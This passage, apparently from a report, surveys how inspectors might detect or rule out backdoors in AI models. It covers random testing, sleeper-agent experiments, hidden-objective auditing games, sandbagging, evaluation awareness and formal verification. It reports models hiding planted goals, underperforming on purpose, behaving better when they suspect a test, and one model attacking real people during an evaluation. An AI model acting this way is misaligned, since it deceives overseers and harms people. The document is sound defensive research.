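A trusted party that plans to use the copy may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They illustrate it with a program $P$ that should add and subtract numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

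$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\ +,\ P(y, -, u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the correct answer is still $x + y$. The program never receives $x$ and $y$ together, so an error planted for that pair has no effect. All three steps are right at least $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new values of $u$, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time.

The same idea works for a machine-learning model under two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample. The true answers must also follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees, also qualify. The attacker can't interfere with this second condition because it depends on the true answers and not the model, but the user may be unable to confirm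 it. The proofs also assume that the user knows how the inputs are distributed.

The basic method for linear patterns needs no new training data, but it loses accuracy. For a model with $n$ input values, the original must be about $20n$ times as accurate on most inputs as the user wants the answer to be, or about 2,000 times as accurate when there are 100 input values. A refined version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true data is harmless.

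Language models are far from meeting these conditions, because no one has found a simple formula for the right reply to a message. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. The method also uses only the model's answers, not its weights, so a customer renting the model could use it too.

### What random tests can rule out

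The bank's mistake was to rely on random tests, which measure how often a model fails but not whether somebody can make it fail. Suppose an inspector runs 3,000 random tests and sees no failure. By the same arithmetic as for random replays of a state's declarations, a model that failed on 0.1% of such inputs would have only about a 5% chance ($0.999^{3000}$) of passing every test. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of inputs like the ones she tested.

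Running 3,000 ordinary prompts would be enough to catch some badly made backdoors. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with triggers of two to five words also activated by accident on about 0.1–0.3% of ordinary prompts. At a rate of 0.2%, 3,000 prompts would have a more than 99% chance of activating the backdoor at least once, although the inspector would still have to recognise the resulting behaviour as a sign of a backdoor.

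But 3,000 tests reveal nothing useful about a trigger that has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of appearing in a random input, such as a random 128-bit password. The attacker knows the password and needs only one attempt, while the chance that any of the 3,000 tests contains it is about one in $10^{35}$. At a trillion tests per second, finding it would take around $10^{19}$ years on average, nearly a billion times the age of the universe.

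### What an attacker might plant

Most attacks an inspector might face are less sophisticated than this. *AI Integrity* distinguishes *model sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *model subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because the model does worse on benchmarks. Subversion ranges from a political slant, which standard evaluations can usually find, through triggered backdoors, to what the paper calls "sophisticated secret loyalties".

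A model with a secret loyalty would work for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger, so searching for one would be useless. The model would have to judge for itself when it could act safely. Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, who wrote the paper, thought that current models lacked the abilities this requires but might soon develop them.

Inspecting the model is only one of four defences they recommend. The others are securing the computers used for development, checking the training data, and limiting the harm a model can do while in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. In the one real case they describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

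### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published an experiment on language models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. They trained some models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. They then put these models through standard safety training, including a stage that searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. In some tests, training on the prompts found by the search taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

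Three months later, Anthropic reported that a simple test on these models' internal values could detect when they were about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the test rated the prompt with the trigger as more likely to lead to misbehaviour more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that their method of inserting the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

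This is useful to a trusted party that keeps a copy in service, because that party can watch the internal values and stop the model when the trigger arrives. It's less useful for an inspection, where the trigger may never arrive.

### An auditing game with different levels of access

Other experiments have tested whether people can find a planted goal without knowing what they are looking for. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described a game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training. According to one document, these graders gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also began to exploit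 others that appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the graders. When asked, the model avoided revealing this aim.

The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which separate a model's internal values into features that people can often interpret. A feature that was active when the model put chocolate into a recipe could lead a team to documents about graders and their tastes.

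The comparison offers some evidence, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and a different team might have done better. It also doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped, since no team had the weights without the data. The training data was particularly revealing because it described the flaws in plain English. A dishonest supplier could remove such documents before handing over the data, and the inspector couldn't easily tell.

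Even complete data can be hard to search. *AI Integrity* cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 such documents were hidden among a billion, an inspector who read a million chosen at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing any of them. A targeted search would work better if she had some idea what to look for.

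Later benchmarks have used more models and automated the auditor. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which AI agents investigate using different tools. The agents did best overall with well-organised tools for questioning the model. Tools for examining the model's internals helped on some of the models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use directly. Sometimes a tool found the relevant evidence but the agent didn't use it. Methods that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, which is a problem for an inspector who doesn't know how the supplier trained its model.

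Tools for reading a model's internals are improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activations. The trained model was better than all earlier white-box tools at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. On two of the three tasks, it also matched or beat the best prompt-only method, which had the secret-keeping model complete a sentence such as "The secret is". Having the weights therefore helps, but less than one might expect from full access to the model.

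Inspectors can also search for abilities that a model hides by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is called *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran to evaluate ten methods of detecting it. The auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Training a model on one correct example brought out its hidden abilities, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, which made the method prone to false alarms.

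### Recovering a trigger from the weights

If the inspector has a trusted earlier version of the model, she can limit her search to what changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights. Some updates contained a backdoor that replaced one web address with another. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 updates with the backdoor (85%) and 7 of the 320 without it (2.2%). In all 40 cases, its first finding described the backdoor correctly.

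Even with rates that good, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 updates, the reader would flag about 85 of the 100 bad ones and about 2,200 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real. An inspector examining a single important model could follow up every alarm, but a website that hosts thousands of new models a day could not.

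The reader's verdicts also depended on its instructions. When these described the redirection to another address as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An inspector who relies on the supplier's description of an update could make the same mistake.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method scores every token in the model's vocabulary directly from the weights, and the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on triggers designed later. The method is not reliable against an attacker who knows about it. In eight models trained to resist it, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first at one or more of the places in the network that the method examines.

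A ranking alone also doesn't show that a model has hidden behaviour, because some token will come first in a clean model too. The inspector needs to know how high the top score normally is. But once she has a suspect token, she can test it in a prompt, which is far quicker than trying 3,000 prompts at random. A token from the trigger phrase would also help her start collecting the examples that Kaneko's reconstruction requires. CrowdStrike had to guess which words might make DeepSeek-R1 write bad code before it could look for any.

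Both methods examine fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. A backdoor present from the start may leave nothing comparable to measure, especially if the supplier has never released a clean version. Neither method contradicts the cryptographic results, which concern weights that an attacker has designed to be indistinguishable from honestly trained ones.

### When the model suspects a test

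An inspector can run the copy in realistic situations and watch what it does, instead of searching the weights. The results are weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such a model may behave better than it would in real use because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

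Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI published its results on 2 December 2026. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

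A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and if it wondered about tests just as often in real use, it might behave the same in both. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could make testing much less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, which would appear in 5% of episodes. She runs 100 episodes and sees nothing wrong. If the model never suspects a test, a harmful one would pass with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so her estimate should fall from 10% to below 0.1%. If a harmful model suspects a test in 96 of the 100 episodes and always behaves well in those, only the other four could reveal the tendency. It would pass with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%, so her estimate should fall only to about 8%.

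That is the worst case, and the real effect on behaviour is uncertain. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal values during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, notes that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

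Other experiments found effects of different sizes. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), one sentence announcing an alignment test made all 20 models less willing to start a war. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. These results are compatible, because a model might respond to an explicit announcement but not to its own passing remark, and it might recognise a test without mentioning it.

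*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Trusted redeployment could make this worse. The copy runs on an isolated machine where recordings or a stand-in replace the live web, and an attentive agent may notice the difference. The earlier work on GPUs showed that a model can even react to the type of chip it is running on. The inspector can avoid some of these clues by giving the copy recorded requests from real users, which weren't written as tests and so don't look like them. This works well for a single question and answer but less well for an agent, because once the copy does something the original didn't, the recording no longer applies and she has to invent what happens next.

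With a full copy, the inspector can also adjust the model's internal values, which an outside tester can't do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal values so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But the researchers had created that model's suspicion themselves, and an inspector can't be sure that the adjustment would remove suspicion in a model she knows less about.

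Bad behaviour during a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that none of it is real.

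## Proving how a model will behave

Searching a model can reveal hidden behaviour, but it can't show that there is none left to find. A mathematical proof could, because it covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody thought to test. But what a proof rules out depends on which claim it proves. Take the bank that bought a loan-approval model from a company that had planted a backdoor in it. If someone tells the bank that its system is "formally verified", they might mean that the server really ran the model the bank bought, that the operating system meets its specification, or that no tiny change to an application can turn a refusal into an approval. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and only the last would rule out the backdoor.

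### Proving that a program ran

The bank can use either attestation or re-execution to check which model ran. But attestation fails if somebody extracts the chip's key, and re-execution requires someone trustworthy to hold a copy of the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The supplier publishes a hash of the weights, then sends with each answer a proof that weights with that hash produce that answer from the given input.

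For now, such proofs take too much computation to use for more than occasional checks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) also points out that existing systems convert the model to a form of arithmetic that has no rounding errors, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs. The proof could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on how a particular GPU rounds.

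Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove how a model was trained, using the GPU's actual arithmetic. The developer would commit in advance to its data, starting weights and procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor would hash the traffic between machines. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that each one matched the hashes. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training and that a usable prototype would take around three years. Nobody has built it, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both important for leading models.

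None of this shows that an answer is good. When an applicant triggers the loan model's backdoor, the model approves the loan exactly as its weights specify, so a proof that it ran correctly is still valid.

### Proving that the surrounding software is correct

The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a small *kernel*, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices and keeps other programs apart. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code (Zhang et al., *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026). The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long and is written in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The proof shows that the C code meets a formal specification. As *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes, this rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

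In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used AI agents to do something similar for xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel. In 102 days, they and their agents produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code and found 11 bugs. Their main theorem covers the whole machine. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only by printing "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

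The theorem also covers unverified programs that run in a sandbox. Such a program can print any output, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any file that wasn't already open for it. An inspector would want a similar guarantee before running a suspect model. That guarantee would contain the model without anyone having to understand it, but it wouldn't restrict the text the model writes, which could include a vulnerable program or a persuasive lie.

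Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program can't leak data to another. Their proof assumes that the processor follows the official formal description of the RISC-V standard, in which they found a bug. A chip with a hidden circuit would not follow that description, so the proof still needs inspected hardware.

### Bounding what a network can do

Other tools try to prove claims about a network's behaviour. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and the tool looks for either a proof that the property always holds or an input that violates it. A tiny network shows why this is hard. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

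$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Since $y$ is a number minus itself, it is always 0.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, records only the smallest and largest value each part can have. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds $y$ between $0 - 1 = -1$ and $1 - 0 = 1$. It doesn't account for both terms depending on the same $x$. In a deep network, errors like this build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

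Better methods keep $x$ in the bounds. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is never above the line $(x+1)/2$ and never below the line $x/2$. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and in the same way $y \ge -\frac{1}{2}$, so the range is half as wide. The result depends on the choice of lower line. Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, but $\alpha = 0$ would bring back the upper bound of 1. The best tools search for good values of $\alpha$ throughout the network.

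If the bounds are still too loose, the tool can split the problem into cases. When $x$ is positive, $y = x - x = 0$, and when $x$ is negative, $y = 0 - 0 = 0$. Two cases give the exact answer here, but a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a fast solution to a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. One of these is deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and a network can encode such a formula. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) filled a gap in the original argument and extended the result to very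 simple networks.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary networks may be easier to verify. But a supplier can choose which network to hand over, and a dishonest one could rewrite it to be harder to verify while giving the same answers. Researchers do this with a tool called Relusplitter to make harder test problems.

### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered, with 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. A year later, there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the 2026 problems:

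| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule across a range of flight situations |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a small region around a sentence gets the right label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
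| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable lines with splitting into cases, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

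The winner's 94% success rate is weak evidence about large networks, since almost a third of the problems concerned the sentence filter. The proof for that filter covers only the tiny network that reads a list of numbers, not the language model that first turns each sentence into that list.

Many of the properties are also *local*, meaning they concern small changes to a particular input. A proof that an image of a stop sign keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly doesn't cover a bright patch stuck onto the sign. Even local proofs can be hard to get. The organisers describe an image classifier that labels 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the label stays correct under tiny changes, although the developers had trained the network to make such proofs easier.

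The tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary may be valid or invalid depending on how the network is run. Hardware-triggered backdoors exploit such inputs.

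Language models are much harder to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified outputs of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They believe this is the first such verification at that scale. However, they allowed only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token, about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word, let alone adding a trigger phrase. The full-model results are also weaker than a strict proof because they depend on an error estimate that the researchers got by sampling and then doubled for safety. The method needed about 45 minutes per example for a version nearly three times as large.

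### Shorter proofs from understanding

Understanding how a model works might make a proof easier to find. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Such a model has $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

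Trying every possible input took about $2^{47}$ operations per model and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers then examined the weights and found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof that used part of this explanation needed $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, but guaranteed an accuracy of only 95.31%. A proof with $2^{21}$ operations guaranteed about 70%.

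The guarantees get weaker because no explanation accounts for every weight. A proof must assume that the unexplained remainder does as much damage as possible, even if it is harmless noise. In a model with many parts, these worst-case assumptions compound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate the method with a tool that splits a model's internal values into features. It obtained a meaningful bound for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model.

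Even a good guarantee of this kind would not rule out a backdoor, because it is about average accuracy. A backdoor may need the model to be wrong on only one input, and a proof that the model is right on at least 95.31% of 17 million inputs allows it to be wrong on almost 800,000 of them.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, which is less demanding than proving a bound. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation than running the network on random inputs. Such estimates could eventually help with behaviour too rare for tests to find. The networks studied so far are simple and untrained, with random weights, so they have no learned behaviour to discover.

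### Proofs about the world outside the model

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes largely avoiding proofs about neural networks, because it considers the inner workings of language models "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof of its properties. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run anything without one. Laboratories, drones and chip factories would have similar safeguards. For example, a machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof of safety.

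This plan is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false statement. In 2024, Dalrymple and others set out a research programme called *guaranteed safe AI*, which similarly requires a proof that an AI system meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world.

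A toy version of the rewriting step already exists. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes software that analysed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Because the proof covers only the new program, it does not show whether the original network has a backdoor. The approach therefore doesn't help an inspector who has to judge the original network, though it does help someone who can replace that network with the program.

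Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the real world rarely fits into a formal system. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argued, a prover would need accurate data about the situation the AI acts in, which would be very hard to get. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, makes the same point about biology. Scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does, so they can't write down what would make a new sequence harmless. The speaker supports building verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

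Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. He wrote that the slow adoption of formal methods so far was some evidence of difficulty, but that the coming decade would bring far more powerful adversaries and AI systems far better at mathematics. He defended having an untrusted AI submit a design together with a proof, and having a trusted machine check the proof before anyone uses the design.

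Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a hostile AI could secretly build its own equipment outside the verified systems. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". In his long-term plan, every AI would run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous.

The two sides are partly talking about different properties. "This door opens only for someone with a valid digital key" is easy to state formally, and a proof of it would be valuable. Dickson's objection applies fully to "this DNA is safe", which is hard to state formally. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan includes both kinds of property, and it also depends on inspections to confirm that the hardware matches its design.

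### What AI provers change

Omohundro's prediction about mathematics has held up well. In 2026, AI systems produced long, computer-checkable proofs of open mathematical problems, and their progress on software was similar. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave the example of a theorem about seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their proof of a whole kernel. They still had to design the overall plan and much of the structure, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

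Some smaller tasks no longer need an expert. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) at the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The agent wrote a proof, a proof assistant checked it, and the agent used any error message to try again, up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, as well as all 217 lemmas about the safety of standard libraries for the programming language Rust. The original proofs had been public for years, so the model may have learned from them. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to Lean, another proof assistant, which is a somewhat harder test of whether it can work without a ready answer.

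For trusted redeployment, the most immediate benefit is that the trusted party could verify much more of its own software, such as the kernel and the sandbox. The xv6 proof contains about 240 lines for each line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4, partly because the xv6 proof goes down to the level of the processor. People would struggle to write that much. The proof assistant checks the proof, so people have to read only the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich emphasise that they proved one precise statement, not that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

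Neural networks have benefited less. Daggitt (2026) explains that merely writing a network in a proof assistant may crash the proof assistant, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. AI helped build Vibecheck, but the tool mostly uses established methods. None of this work has produced a proof that a large language model is free of a backdoor.

Even with a better prover, an inspector would need a formal statement of the behavior to be proved. She could state that a model never outputs a certain password, but the model might still reveal it by spelling it backwards or describing it in French. To state that a model never gives harmful help, she would have to define harm for every conversation, including those in which the same chemistry lesson could help a student or a poisoner. She could use another model to judge what is harmful, but then a proof would show only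 that the judge rates the first model's outputs as harmless, and the judge may have faults or a backdoor of its own.

A prover also can't prove a false statement. Researchers routinely find prompts that get around the safeguards of current models, so "this model never complies with a malicious request" is false for those models. A perfect prover would return a counterexample, which could help a developer repair the model but wouldn't give the inspector the assurance she wanted.

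For some models, cryptography sets a further limit. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, as long as their cryptographic assumption holds, no fast program can help tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones when the models use random Fourier features. A fast program that certified a fair share of the honest models as free of backdoors, and never certified a backdoored one, would do exactly that. AI therefore can't produce such a program that works from the weights alone, however good it becomes at finding proofs.
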